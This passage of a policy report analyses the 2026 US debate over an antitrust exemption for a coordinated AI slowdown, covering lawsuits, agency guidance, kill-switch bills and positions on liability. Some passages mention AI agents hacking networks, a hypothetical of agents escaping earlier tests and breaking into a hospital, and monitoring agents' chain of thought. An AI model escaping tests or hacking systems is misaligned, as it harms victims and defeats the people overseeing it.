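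Amodei wrote in the essay that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He was explaining why companies might accept the plan, and the remark makes sense as politics, but a plaintiff's lawyer could cite it. Under the July bill, companies would have to prove that they had agreed to a delay almost exclusively for security, and a statement that the delay also protects everybody's market position would not help them.

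Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, agreed with Amodei within hours, according to Trent. Their companies and Anthropic are the four defendants in the private suit filed that month over an alleged joint slowdown. Competitors may lobby together for a change in the law, and publicly supporting a proposal is not an agreement to carry it out. But a company that slowed down soon after its chief executive endorsed the idea would find it harder to persuade a court that it had decided alone.

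The chief executives agreed less about who should be in charge. In July, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei wanted a federal agency, similar to the Federal Aviation Administration, that could block model releases from the agency's first day. Hassabis preferred an industry-funded standards body overseen by the government, starting with voluntary reviews that might later become compulsory. Altman proposed a US-led international forum that would certify countries and companies and deny access to markets and models to those that did not comply.

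Some critics doubted that even the first step would work without a legal duty. Amodei compared his embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026) replied in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors are there only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He predicted that evaluators who worked at Anthropic for a fraction of its employees' pay would eventually apply for jobs there. Amodei did ask governments to make the arrangement compulsory for other companies, but until they do, Anthropic could withdraw its invitation.

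### The first replies, 12 to 14 September

David Sacks replied on X on Saturday night that the companies should go ahead, since "you guys are the frontier". *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders, 2026), which reviews that weekend's statements, reports that the Washington Post quoted another line from his reply, telling them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". Sacks had already dismissed Amodei's regulatory ideas in August as a "DMV for AI", and Amodei had defended them in what Kahn (2026) called a rare post on X.

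Sacks was right that any company could slow down on its own. Anthropic could have delayed its next model that evening without anyone's permission. If he meant that the companies could agree to slow down together, that was bad legal advice, because a White House adviser's social media post does not bind courts or customers who might sue. His answer also did not help with the competitive pressure that the July signers had described.

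At a golf tournament in Ireland, President Trump told reporters that whoever wins in AI wins, and blamed the warnings on "negative forces" raising things that would not happen. The Washington Post reported on 13 September that he had rejected the calls for a slowdown because of competition from China. On 14 September he posted on Truth Social that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "is a HOAX". In the same post, he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them, and said that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way and that data centres would drive economic growth more than oil had (post linked in Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). He gave no opinion on antitrust law.

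Kevin Hassett, one of Trump's economic advisers, sounded less dismissive. He told Fox on Sunday that the administration was studying a "kill switch" and would like the private sector to run any slowdown. Of the three White House replies, this one came closest to what Amodei wanted. It also led most directly to the antitrust problem. A slowdown run by the private sector would need either one company willing to fall behind or several willing to make an agreement, and Hassett did not say which he had in mind.

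House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium on AI development in interviews that Sunday on NBC's *Meet the Press* and CNN's *State of the Union*. He warned about China and said the companies had a corporate responsibility to make their products safe. On CNN he said Congress should "not smother American innovation". According to Politico, he wanted the heads of the AI companies to meet the president, possibly the next day.

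Spencer Cox, the Republican governor of Utah, responded to Johnson's remarks on CBS's *Face the Nation* later that morning. Cox also ruled out a moratorium, but said the federal government needed "a much bigger role". He said he was "embarrassed by the response from Congress to just about everything". Governors had helped defeat the 2025 attempts to override state AI laws, and Cox's complaint showed that a Republican governor could want both more federal action on AI and less federal interference with the states. He did not mention an antitrust exemption either.

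Johnson's colleagues in the House leadership scheduled a vote that week on a different AI bill, the Ratepayer Protection Act, which the Energy and Commerce Committee had approved 52 to 0. The act would require state regulators to consider making data centres that draw 100 megawatts or more pay the full cost of the power equipment built for them, though regulators could decide against it. Saunders suggests that voters can see their stake in electricity costs without having a view on superintelligence, which is a plausible reason why members of both parties found the act easier to support than any limit on frontier models.

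### The antitrust question, from 15 September

The first clear answers on antitrust law came on Tuesday 15 September. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that asked Washington for more safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions so they could agree to limit development, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

His suspicion has some basis, because a company that expected Congress to order a slowdown would have less use for an exemption. But the two requests are compatible. Congress might take years to pass binding rules, and Amodei was worried about the next 6 to 12 months. An exemption could let companies slow down together before the rules took effect, or slow down more than the rules required. Ferguson's opinion matters more than most officials' because his agency could sue over a joint slowdown.

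Two Republican senators rejected the idea of an exemption on the same day, according to *Smackdown for AI companies seeking 'antitrust exemption'* (Mark, 2026), a blog post about their remarks. Either senator could stop the Senate from passing the July bill by unanimous consent, the only quick way to pass it before the election, though the two of them cannot defeat a bill that has 60 supporters.

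The administration's position became firmer in October. By then AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that the Trump administration described the request as "moat-digging". In business slang a moat is an advantage that keeps competitors out, so the administration was accusing the leading developers of using safety as an excuse to protect their lead. The accusation fits an agreement among the four largest companies better than a limit on every company, which would hold back the leaders too. But a limit on every company can also benefit the leaders by freezing the existing order of the market.

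The administration had two reasons to refuse, and a lobbyist who answered one would still face the other. Trump thought regulation would ruin the companies, while his officials thought an antitrust exemption would make them too secure.

### The push for a vote before the recess

Also on 15 September, Axios published a letter in which Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on S. 2938, their September 2025 bill to require developers to join an Energy Department testing programme. They wrote that recent hacking by groups of AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". The Senate had sent the bill to Ted Cruz's Commerce Committee a year earlier. The sponsors appealed to the leaders because they wanted a route to a floor vote that did not depend on him.

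Johnson had indicated that the House would take no action on AI before it left for a six-week recess that would last until after Election Day. Even if the Senate had taken up the bill at once and found 60 votes to end debate, the House would not have been in session to pass it.

John Kennedy, the Louisiana Republican who had asked Altman in 2023 which rules he would write, planned to seek unanimous consent on 16 September for a narrower bill. It would require AI companies to have a kill switch that they, not the government, would control. Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that Kennedy did not know whether anyone would object. He thought a wider AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterm elections and unlikely to pass in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress. In the House, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican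 Nathaniel Moran of Texas had their own kill-switch bill.

A kill switch appealed to people who agreed on little else, including a White House adviser, a conservative senator and a California Democrat, probably because supporting it committed them to little. It would help a company shut down a system that was already causing harm but wouldn't limit how quickly the company built the next one, so a member of Congress could vote for it and still oppose any form of pacing.

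Other members took the opportunity to promote their existing bills. Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte campaigned for the FRONTIER Act. Suhas Subramanyam, another of its sponsors, and Russell Fry, a South Carolina Republican, were founding an Innovators Caucus for small AI businesses. They wanted the caucus to begin work on a federal framework and give smaller companies a say in it.

### The exemption senators won and lost

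On 17 September Ashley Gold of Semafor reported that Congress had come closer to granting an antitrust exemption than the public argument suggested. Gold wrote that senators had secured a narrow one for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, but that it was dropped during negotiations.

The text was probably an amendment by Adam Schiff and Jim Banks, whose main provisions the Congressional Record (2026) prints in full. They submitted it on 13 July to S. 4784, the Senate's version of the NDAA. The Senate ordered it "to lie on the table", a routine step that keeps an amendment available for senators to take up later rather than defeating it. The more promising route into the bill was the manager's amendment, a package of provisions that the senators in charge of a bill agree to add as a group.

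That package was also to include three measures that would make it harder for China to obtain AI chips and the machines that make them, according to a news report posted on 15 July by Sen. Jim Banks (2026). The same report said the fate of the Senate's defence bill was still uncertain. On 23 July Schiff and Banks introduced the exemption as a separate bill.

The provision was dropped in negotiations, so no roll call shows how many senators opposed it, or whether they disliked the exemption itself or gave it up for something else. Leaders of a defence bill often drop measures that threaten to delay the rest. The episode is decent evidence that some important senators found an exemption acceptable in early summer, when few people were paying attention, but it is little guide to what they would do after the country's most powerful AI companies publicly asked for one in September.

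The wording of the 13 July amendment also helps to date the changes that its sponsors made over the summer. Schiff and Banks had already removed the FTC from the notice requirement, but in most other respects they had kept the text that Bob Latta proposed in June:

| Provision | 18 June, Latta | 13 July, Schiff and Banks | 23 July, separate bill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who receives notice of a delay | Attorney General and FTC | Attorney General | Head of the Antitrust Division |
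| What companies may do about delays | Exchange information or help to coordinate "strategies" | The same | Make agreements to delay |
| Place of theft by a hostile country in the list of risks | Fifth | Fifth | First |
| Risk needed to cover self-improving AI | "Reasonable" | "Reasonable" | "Substantial" |

In the last ten days before they introduced the bill, the sponsors therefore put China first and gave clear protection to agreements to delay. If the earlier draft was the version that senators had accepted for the defence bill, it gave companies less certainty about a joint pause than the version later debated in public.

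### Hawley's hearing on liability

On 29 September Trump and Johnson met AI executives in private, and the White House announced that the executives had signed safety commitments, which Trump called "morally binding". The next day Hawley held a hearing on how to make AI companies legally responsible (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026). He held it in a subcommittee he chairs on the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, where he could call witnesses without Cruz's agreement but could not advance S. 2938, which was in Cruz's committee.

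Hawley planned a bill that would make companies liable for designing AI agents recklessly and users liable for deploying them recklessly. It would also make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to AI companies, and to users who deploy an agent to commit a crime. He described the agents as "a product." He had invited Altman, who declined. OpenAI said the invitation had arrived only the previous Friday and that the company had held dozens of meetings with members of both parties in recent weeks.

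Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that existing law offered some remedies. The FTC can act against unfair and deceptive practices, and people who are harmed can sue under state tort law. He thought criminal law would be harder to apply, because hacking statutes often require proof of intent and were written with human hackers in mind. He wanted Congress to go further than Hawley and adopt strict liability for AI developers, under which a victim does not have to show that the company was at fault.

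The difference would matter to a hospital whose emergency room shut down because an AI agent broke into its network. Under Hawley's standard, the hospital would need evidence of recklessness, such as proof that the developer saw its agents escape from earlier tests and released them without better controls. The company would hold most of that evidence. Under strict liability, the hospital would only have to prove that the agent caused the damage. A prosecutor would have the hardest job, because the people at the company may not have intended any break-in.

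Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models, made recommendations closer to the first step of Amodei's plan. He wanted embedded evaluations to be compulsory while companies develop models and use them internally. He also asked that developers preserve an agent's "chain of thought", the written reasoning it produces as it works, so that investigators can follow what it did.

Most of the other Republicans on the subcommittee stayed closer to the president's position. Rick Scott of Florida said several times that the Chinese Communist Party wants to destroy the American way of life and that the country had to remain competitive. Joni Ernst of Iowa acknowledged people's fears about AI but did not want the United States to fall behind China. Ashley Moody, also of Florida, was more interested in specific measures. She raised fraud and harm to children and asked the witnesses about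 information sharing and incident reports.

Liability and antitrust are separate questions, although both affect how fast companies move. A developer that expects to pay for the damage its agents do has a reason to be careful even when no competitor agrees to wait, and it needs no antitrust exemption to act on that reason. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's remarks also concerned liability, and they do not show whether he would support letting AI companies agree on a delay.

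### Differences among Democrats

Democrats generally wanted heavier regulation than Republicans, but both parties were divided, according to *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026). At Hawley's hearing, the Democrats focused on mandatory standards and reviews. Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said more people now understood that the country could not rely on voluntary commitments, which might prove to be "empty declarations". Blumenthal again asked for a vote on the testing bill.

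Schiff and Whitesides wanted to legalize cooperation between companies without making it conditional on new safety duties. Trahan wanted both the duties and an antitrust exemption, in separate bills. Lieu supported the exemption and a kill switch, but he had also privately suggested that party leaders create a bipartisan select committee on AI if Democrats won the House in November. That plan gave him less reason to accept a weak compromise in September.

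Karpf reports that Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, instead pointed out that the agency could already be much more aggressive in holding AI companies liable for harm. That would require no new law, but it would require a commission that wanted to use its powers. Ferguson, who now led the commission, shared her distrust of large technology companies' motives, at least on this subject, but had not said he would follow her advice.

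### Positions on the two questions

The table gives each actor's most recent known position, as of October 2026, on binding federal rules for developers and on an antitrust exemption. "Unknown" means that there is no known public statement on the question, not that the actor is neutral.

| Actor | Binding rules for developers | Antitrust exemption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| President Trump | Against; said strong regulation could bankrupt the industry (14 September) | Unknown |
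| David Sacks, White House adviser | Against a "DMV for AI" (August) | Unknown; said companies need no permission to slow down (12 September) |
| Kevin Hassett, White House adviser | Unknown; said officials were studying a kill switch (13 September) | Unknown; wanted the private sector to run any slowdown |
| Scott Bessent, Treasury Secretary | Unknown; his remarks concerned liability | Unknown |
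| Andrew Ferguson, FTC chair | Unknown | Sceptical; doubted the companies' sincerity (15 September) |
| Trump administration, as quoted by Law360 | Not addressed in the remark | Against; "moat-digging" (October) |
| Mike Johnson, House Speaker (R) | Against burdensome rules; companies are responsible for safety (13 September) | Unknown |
| Spencer Cox, governor of Utah (R) | For a larger federal role, but no moratorium (13 September) | Unknown |
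| Josh Hawley, senator (R) | For compulsory testing and liability (September) | Unknown |
| Richard Blumenthal, senator (D) | For compulsory testing (September) | Unknown |
| John Kennedy, senator (R) | For a kill switch under company control (16 September) | Unknown |
| Andy Kim, senator (D) | For; voluntary commitments are not enough (30 September) | Unknown |
| Rick Scott and Joni Ernst, senators (R) | Unknown; both stressed competition with China (30 September) | Unknown |
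| Ashley Moody, senator (R) | Unknown; asked about incident reporting (30 September) | Unknown |
| Two Republican senators | Unknown | Against (15 September) |
| Adam Schiff (D) and Jim Banks (R), senators | Unknown | For; sponsors (July) |
| Bob Latta, representative (R) | Unknown | For; sponsor (June and July) |
| George Whitesides, representative (D) | For federal monitoring of self-improving AI (August) | For; sponsor (July) |
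| Pat Harrigan, representative (R) | For federal monitoring of self-improving AI (August) | Unknown |
| Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D), representatives | For; sponsors of the FRONTIER Act (July) | For; cosponsors (July) |
| Suhas Subramanyam, representative (D) | For; sponsor of the FRONTIER Act (July) | Unknown |
| Ted Lieu, representative (D) | For a compulsory kill switch (September) | For; cosponsor (July) |
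| Nathaniel Moran, representative (R) | For a compulsory kill switch (September) | Unknown |
| Lina Khan, former FTC chair | Wants stronger use of existing FTC powers (September) | Unknown |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | For an agency able to block releases (July) | Asked for government support for coordination that is legally difficult (12 September) |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | For a standards body, voluntary at first (July) | Backed Amodei's call (September); Google endorsed the July bill |
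| Sam Altman, OpenAI | For international certification (July) | Backed Amodei's call (September); no more specific view known |
| Elon Musk, SpaceX | Unknown | Backed Amodei's call (September); no more specific view known |

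## The argument over whether an antitrust exemption is needed

Between June and November 2026, companies, lobbies, campaigners and scholars argued over whether AI developers needed an antitrust exemption. Some thought only an act of Congress would satisfy the companies' lawyers. Others preferred guidance from the Justice Department and the FTC, or thought existing law already allowed genuine safety work. Antimonopoly writers thought an exemption would shelter a cartel. The camps often had different conduct in mind. For example, a lawyer who says the law lets rivals warn each other about jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards) does not contradict one who says it forbids them to agree to stop training new models.

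### The case for a statute

Anthropic raised the idea of a joint pause before its chief executive's September essay. Its research arm, the Anthropic Institute, published a piece on AI that could design its own successor without human help. The company said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Felstead replied on 29 June that, under current law, Anthropic's lawyers might have good reason to advise against such an agreement.

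Both Felstead and Anthropic think a pause by one company would achieve little except change which company leads. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against technological catastrophe, asked every lab to pause training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no lab paused, since none could be confident that the others would follow. If Felstead and Anthropic are right, only a joint pause is worth having, and a joint pause also carries the most antitrust risk.

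A company's general counsel may advise against a pact even without expecting to lose in court. Felstead lists the risks as years of litigation, triple damages, follow-on class actions, and state attorneys general who do not have to follow federal enforcement choices. The best argument for an exemption is that guidance from federal agencies would leave private plaintiffs free to sue, and only a statute can require a court to rule against them.

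The companies were also complaining about antitrust law before they began campaigning for a slowdown. In 2023 Anthropic asked regulators to explain what safety coordination the law permits, according to the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026). In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models, but only ones that were already public. Felstead suggested in March that fear of regulators might be the reason for this limit. Ordinary secrecy could explain it equally well, because neither company would want a rival studying a product before its launch.

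Supporters of a statute gained a concrete example on 18 September, when four consumers filed *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the plaintiffs rely on press reports and executives' public statements, without leaked emails, confidential witnesses or minutes of meetings. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other companies' replies as acceptance, so in their account the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public".

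The plaintiffs also cite the companies' interest in legal permission as evidence against them. Amodei had written that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The plaintiffs argue that this proves the companies understood they were coordinating, and that going ahead without a waiver proves intent. If a court accepted that reasoning, any company that publicly asked for legal clarity would be creating evidence against itself.

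The plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and claim that slower progress harms them by making their subscriptions worth less. They object to a private agreement that lets the companies "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. According to the Associated Press, they also do not object to a company slowing down alone, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

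The suit shows that public talk of cooperation can get a company sued, but not that the law forbids the cooperation. The plaintiffs still have to prove that the four companies committed themselves to something and did not merely share an opinion. An exemption like the one in the July bill might not have prevented the suit, because it offers a defence that the companies would have to prove.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed in mid-September that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. This is awkward for supporters of a statute, because antitrust law had evidently not deterred the collaboration. Andreessen Horowitz's *Response to the FTC and the DOJ's Request for Comment* (2026), submitted in April, points out that large technology companies often kept collaborating after the agencies withdrew their guidelines, because the companies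 could afford to have lawyers review each project. The venture capital firm, which invests in start-ups, thinks legal uncertainty hurts small companies most.

### Whether safety can excuse a restraint

How much the companies need a statute depends on how a court would treat a safety defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), still the leading case, the Supreme Court rejected the engineers' defence of their ban on competitive bidding as a safety measure, without considering whether bidding was dangerous. The Court reasoned that Congress had decided when it passed the Sherman Act that competition produces better results, so judges may not decide that it produces worse ones in a particular industry. An industry that believes it is special should take the argument to Congress, which can grant an exemption for a specific purpose.

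The decision is therefore both the main obstacle to defending a pause in court and the best legal authority for asking Congress to permit one.

The antitrust risk depends on what the companies agree to do. If they write a common test for dangerous capabilities, they can argue that it helps competition by making models easier for customers to compare. If they agree not to train models above a certain size, their main justification is that racing is dangerous, and the Supreme Court rejected that kind of argument in National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States. An agreement to hold back any model that fails the common test falls between these two. The companies could say that customers will buy more AI if they trust it, though a judge might think this was an afterthought.

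Felstead's suggestion that courts might be more lenient where most of the victims are not customers rests on a weak distinction, because people who drive over a badly designed bridge did not hire the engineer either. AI differs mainly in the possible scale of the harm, and no court has said that a large enough danger changes the rule.

One contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's symposium *AI & Antitrust* (2026) worried that if courts or agencies let one social goal outweigh harm to competition, other industries would seek exceptions for their own goals. Another recalled a "long history" of industries using safety as cover for anticompetitive standards.

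In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association over devices that reduce pollution from cars. The companies had shared patents and research on these devices since the 1950s, which looked public-spirited. The government alleged that they had also agreed not to compete in developing the devices and to install them only on agreed dates. For example, it accused them of trying in 1964 to delay exhaust controls in California until the 1967 models. After the state approved devices made by outside suppliers, the carmakers found that they could fit their own to the 1966 models.

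The companies settled in the autumn of 1969 without admitting anything. The consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce, barred them from agreeing to delay pollution controls and required them to give others royalty-free licenses to the patents they had shared. No judge ruled on the allegations, so the case set no precedent on whether the conduct was illegal.

Supporters of a pause can fairly answer that the carmakers allegedly delayed a safety device, while AI companies would delay a dangerous product. But a single agreement could delay both. Suppose five developers adopt a common method for monitoring AI agents, and one of them later invents a better but more expensive method. If the five have promised to change methods only together, they have done what the government accused the carmakers of doing. They could avoid this by agreeing on a minimum that each company is free to exceed.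 The California episode also suggests that outsiders are a useful check, because the delay became hard to defend once someone else had built a working device.

### Guidance from the agencies

Several groups wanted the Justice Department and the FTC to act without waiting for Congress. Most had said so in the spring, in response to the agencies' inquiry on collaboration between competitors. Their proposals became the main alternative to the July bill.

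In May the Competitive Enterprise Institute asked for a safe harbour for AI safety and cybersecurity, meaning a category of conduct that the agencies promise to leave alone. It hoped that voluntary work by the industry would reduce the demand for heavy regulation. It also identified a gap that the agencies could close themselves. Their 2014 statement on cybersecurity covers technical details such as internet addresses and the signatures of known threats, but AI developers also want to share other information, including jailbreaks and cases of data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model's training data.

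Alden Abbott, a former general counsel of the FTC, made a similar request for safety testing and technical standards in a comment published by the Mercatus Center. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) asked the agencies to confirm favourable treatment for safety standards open to every company on equal terms.

None of these proposals would protect a pause by the leading developers. Abbott would exclude bare agreements on output from any safe harbour. Andreessen Horowitz would give no protection to companies with market power in highly concentrated industries, and it wants the agencies to stay very suspicious of rivals that share their future output and innovation plans. ICLE would restore the old general safe harbour for partners whose combined market share is no more than 20 per cent, a limit that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together would almost certainly exceed. Felstead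 goes furthest and wants new guidelines to describe when the agencies would weigh the benefits of a pause instead of condemning it outright.

Agency guidance would not have stopped the plaintiffs in *Buist*, but its defenders think its flexibility makes up for this. One contributor to the Chamber's symposium feared that Congress would write rules that the technology soon made obsolete or that reflected the politics of the moment, whereas agencies can easily amend or withdraw guidance. But easy withdrawal is a drawback for a company planning a joint project over several years, and the agencies did withdraw guidance in 2024.

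A business review letter from the Justice Department would suit a single project better, though supporters of a statute say these letters take too long. Madhavi Singh, writing in April for ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, replied that the Department can act quickly when it wants to. During the COVID-19 pandemic, it expedited its approval of several joint efforts by medical suppliers. But those suppliers were trying to get more masks and medicine to hospitals, and officials would find it much harder to quickly approve a proposal by companies to supply less.

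The Chamber's symposium, published on 17 November, is the best summary of what antitrust specialists thought by the end of the period. The Chamber asked experts from across the political spectrum whether antitrust law should treat an agreement to slow the release of new AI capabilities as ordinary safety cooperation or as something that needs special protection. It quoted seven answers anonymously. Only one contributor was open to an exemption, and would have accepted guidance instead. The most common answer was that the rule of reason could handle genuine cooperation, and that guidance or a prompt business review would help.

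These answers are a selection of expert opinion, not a poll, and the Chamber, the country's largest business lobby, did not endorse any of them. Several contributors also seem to have been thinking of narrow safety work, although the question was about slowing down, so their confidence in existing law is weaker evidence about a pause than it appears.

Guidance is politically easier than an exemption. Andrew Ferguson doubted the companies' motives in September as FTC chair, but Felstead notes that he voted against withdrawing the old guidelines in 2024, when he was a commissioner. He could therefore support new ones without contradicting himself.

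### OpenAI and the case for existing law

OpenAI's public position differed from Anthropic's. Two days after Amodei's essay, Altman wrote that OpenAI would welcome a federal framework of consistent safety requirements but did not believe it needed "to wait for an antitrust exemption" or for legislation before starting work.

He was talking about work that would give people confidence in the companies' safety, and he did not say that rivals could lawfully agree to slow down. Amodei had asked for a waiver for conversations, so the two positions may be closer than the lawsuit suggests. But Law360 reported in October that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, so at least some companies wanted more than permission to talk.

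Some antitrust lawyers agree with Altman about the safety work. Evan Miller of the law firm Vinson & Elkins argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the companies have more room for this work than the dispute over a waiver implies. Miller identifies several existing routes, which differ in how much protection and oversight they provide. A contributor to the Chamber's symposium suggested a standard-setting organisation, but conceded that without an exemption, companies' fear of legal risk might prevent some useful cooperation.

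This camp is probably right that existing law is good enough for most of the possible safety projects on Felstead's own list, which includes testing one another's models, reporting incidents, exchanging research methods, pooling computing power, setting standards and pausing development. Most of these projects don't directly restrict what the companies sell. They still carry risks, since engineers testing a rival's unreleased model could learn when it will go on sale, but companies can manage those risks with ordinary precautions such as an independent tester. Existing law is least helpful for a pause, which does directly restrict sales and is the
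 proposal that made the exemption famous.

Other large companies said less. Google endorsed the July bill, but praised only its provisions on sharing threats and developing standards. Neither Meta nor Microsoft has a known public position on the exemption. Both belong to the Frontier Model Forum, whose director told Congress that antitrust law had made its members cautious. This suggests that the two companies have some sympathy for clearer rules on sharing information, but it doesn't show whether they would want to join a slowdown. Meta was not among the four defendants in *Buist*, and because it is trying to catch up, it has good reason to distrust a limit agreed by the companies ahead of it.

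### The cartel objection

Antimonopoly writers were the harshest critics. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026), a Washington Monthly article of 7 October, calls the request for an exemption "a ruse". Daniel Hanley is a senior legal analyst at the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against corporate concentration. The article accepts private talks about AI safety as a stopgap and offers a plan for structuring them until "real leadership arrives in Washington".

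The plan answers the claim that opponents of an exemption must also oppose cooperation. If companies can hold useful talks under current law, they have less need for Congress to change it. But a well-structured meeting does not make every subject lawful. Companies could meet with lawyers present and a published agenda, and still break the law by agreeing on a common release date.

*Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026), an article in the left-leaning magazine the American Prospect, argued that panic was producing bad policy and that the government should enforce existing laws against the companies. Altman, by contrast, wanted to rely on existing law to start cooperating. Wimbish and Dayen saw "cartelization" in reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were setting up a body to regulate themselves.

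The article also suggests that the real reason for wanting a slowdown could be financial, since OpenAI and Anthropic were spending investors' money very quickly. The theory makes economic sense. Each developer pays for an enormous training run partly because its rivals are doing so, and if all of them waited, they would all save money without losing customers to one another. A jury could believe that the executives were sincere about the dangers and also liked the savings.

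The evidence for the theory is mixed, and the public record does not establish what the companies wanted. Karpf, another critic of Amodei, noted in the same week that Anthropic had just reported two consecutive profitable quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public, which does not fit a company desperate to cut its spending. Altman said that weekend that OpenAI would not go public this year because of safety concerns. A company short of cash gives up a lot by postponing a share sale, though it might also welcome a respectable reason to postpone one that was likely to go badly.

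Singh shows how even sharing information, the part of the July bill that attracted the least criticism, can harm competitors. In April, under a scheme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave more than 40 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Apple, early access to its Mythos model so that they could repair weaknesses in important software. Google could use the model to secure its browser, while makers of smaller browsers had to wait. The security company CrowdStrike was a member, but smaller security firms were not. Singh thinks a court could treat the scheme as a joint refusal to deal with outsiders, which is sometimes illegal per se.

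Anthropic had a serious reason to limit access, since a general release would have given criminals the same hacking abilities. Singh accepts that the risks are real and wants the Justice Department to review the arrangement, not forbid it. The department could ask, for instance, how long the exclusive access should last and whether members were using the model to improve products unrelated to security. An exemption that companies can use without approval would remove their main reason to submit to such a review.

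Consumer groups concentrated on regulation. Public Citizen's *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI 'Warning' Letter* accuses OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and others of signing a public warning about AI while fighting safeguards. That is a reason to doubt the signatories' sincerity, but Public Citizen did not mention the exemption. Consumer Reports has no known position on the exemption either, even though AI subscribers would pay for a slowdown that turned out to be a cartel.

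### Where left and right agree

Some conservatives had reached a similar conclusion. On 14 September, the day before the American Prospect published its article, the conservative site Townhall published *Congress Wants to Hand Big AI a Government-Protected Monopoly* (Bolt, 2026), which warns that regulation could cement the largest companies' control of AI. Senator Hawley wants much stricter rules for the same companies, but he told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would give them an antitrust exemption.

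The left-wing writers distrust concentrated private power, and most of them want the government to use its authority against the companies. Bolt and many other conservatives think the government creates monopolies when it writes rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Start-up investors such as Andreessen Horowitz share that concern and also have money at stake. All three groups expect today's leading companies to help design any joint limit on AI, and to do so in their own favour.

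Both traditions have also long disliked exemptions. At a Department of Justice roundtable in 2018, during the first Trump administration, an official warned that unnecessary exemptions have "a real cost to consumers". The Open Markets Institute (2018) told the same roundtable that it was generally sceptical of exemptions but accepted that a few narrow ones can help keep markets open. Sponsors might therefore win over some antimonopoly groups if an exemption admitted small companies on equal terms and required someone outside the industry to approve each delay, neither of which the July bill does.

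This alliance can help block an exemption, but its members could not easily agree on what should replace it. Wimbish and Dayen want tougher enforcement, the Competitive Enterprise Institute wants a safe harbour that would make regulation less necessary, and Hawley wants compulsory testing.

### A slowdown ordered by the government

One contributor to the Chamber's symposium opposed an exemption, preferring that the government regulate frontier models before their release. The contributor thought the major developers had already shown that their incentives would not keep people safe. Such regulation would change the antitrust question completely, because obeying a law is not an agreement between rivals. Felstead calls a law requiring developers to stop at a certain level of capability the cleanest solution, but he thinks Congress is unlikely to pass one soon.

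Encouragement from officials would not have the same effect. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies that had bought up surplus petrol to support its price argued that federal officials had known about and approved the programme. The Supreme Court replied that officials could not grant an immunity that Congress had not given them. If a White House adviser told the leading developers to organise a slowdown among themselves, they would be in much the same position as the oil companies. The plaintiffs in *Buist* anticipated this defence by stating that no agency had compelled the four companies to act.

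| How the slowdown happens | Agreement between rivals? | Main legal question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One company decides alone | No | None under section 1 |
| Rivals agree among themselves | Yes | Whether a court condemns the agreement per se or weighs its effects |
| Officials encourage rivals to agree | Yes | The same, because encouragement is not a defence |
| Congress exempts the agreement | Yes | Whether the companies met the conditions of the exemption |
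| A statute or official order requires it | No, if each company simply obeys | Whether the government had the power to give the order and used it lawfully |

A government order would shift the legal risk from the companies to the government. A developer that objected would sue the agency, and the judge would ask whether Congress had authorised the order and whether the evidence supported it. Safety would be a valid justification for the order, because the rule in the engineers' case limits private agreements and does not stop Congress from deciding that an industry should compete less.

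Antitrust law would still apply to any agreement between the companies that went beyond what the government required. Suppose an agency ordered every frontier developer to wait 90 days between finishing a model and releasing it. Two companies that each waited 90 days would be safe from antitrust liability. If they privately agreed to wait 150, a customer could sue over the extra 60 days. A customer could also sue if the companies used their meetings with the agency to agree on what to charge after release.

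An order would also bind companies that don't want to slow down. An exemption only permits an agreement, so a developer could refuse to sign and take customers from the companies that slowed down.

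## Voluntary commitments and a bill drafted by Anthropic, June to October 2026

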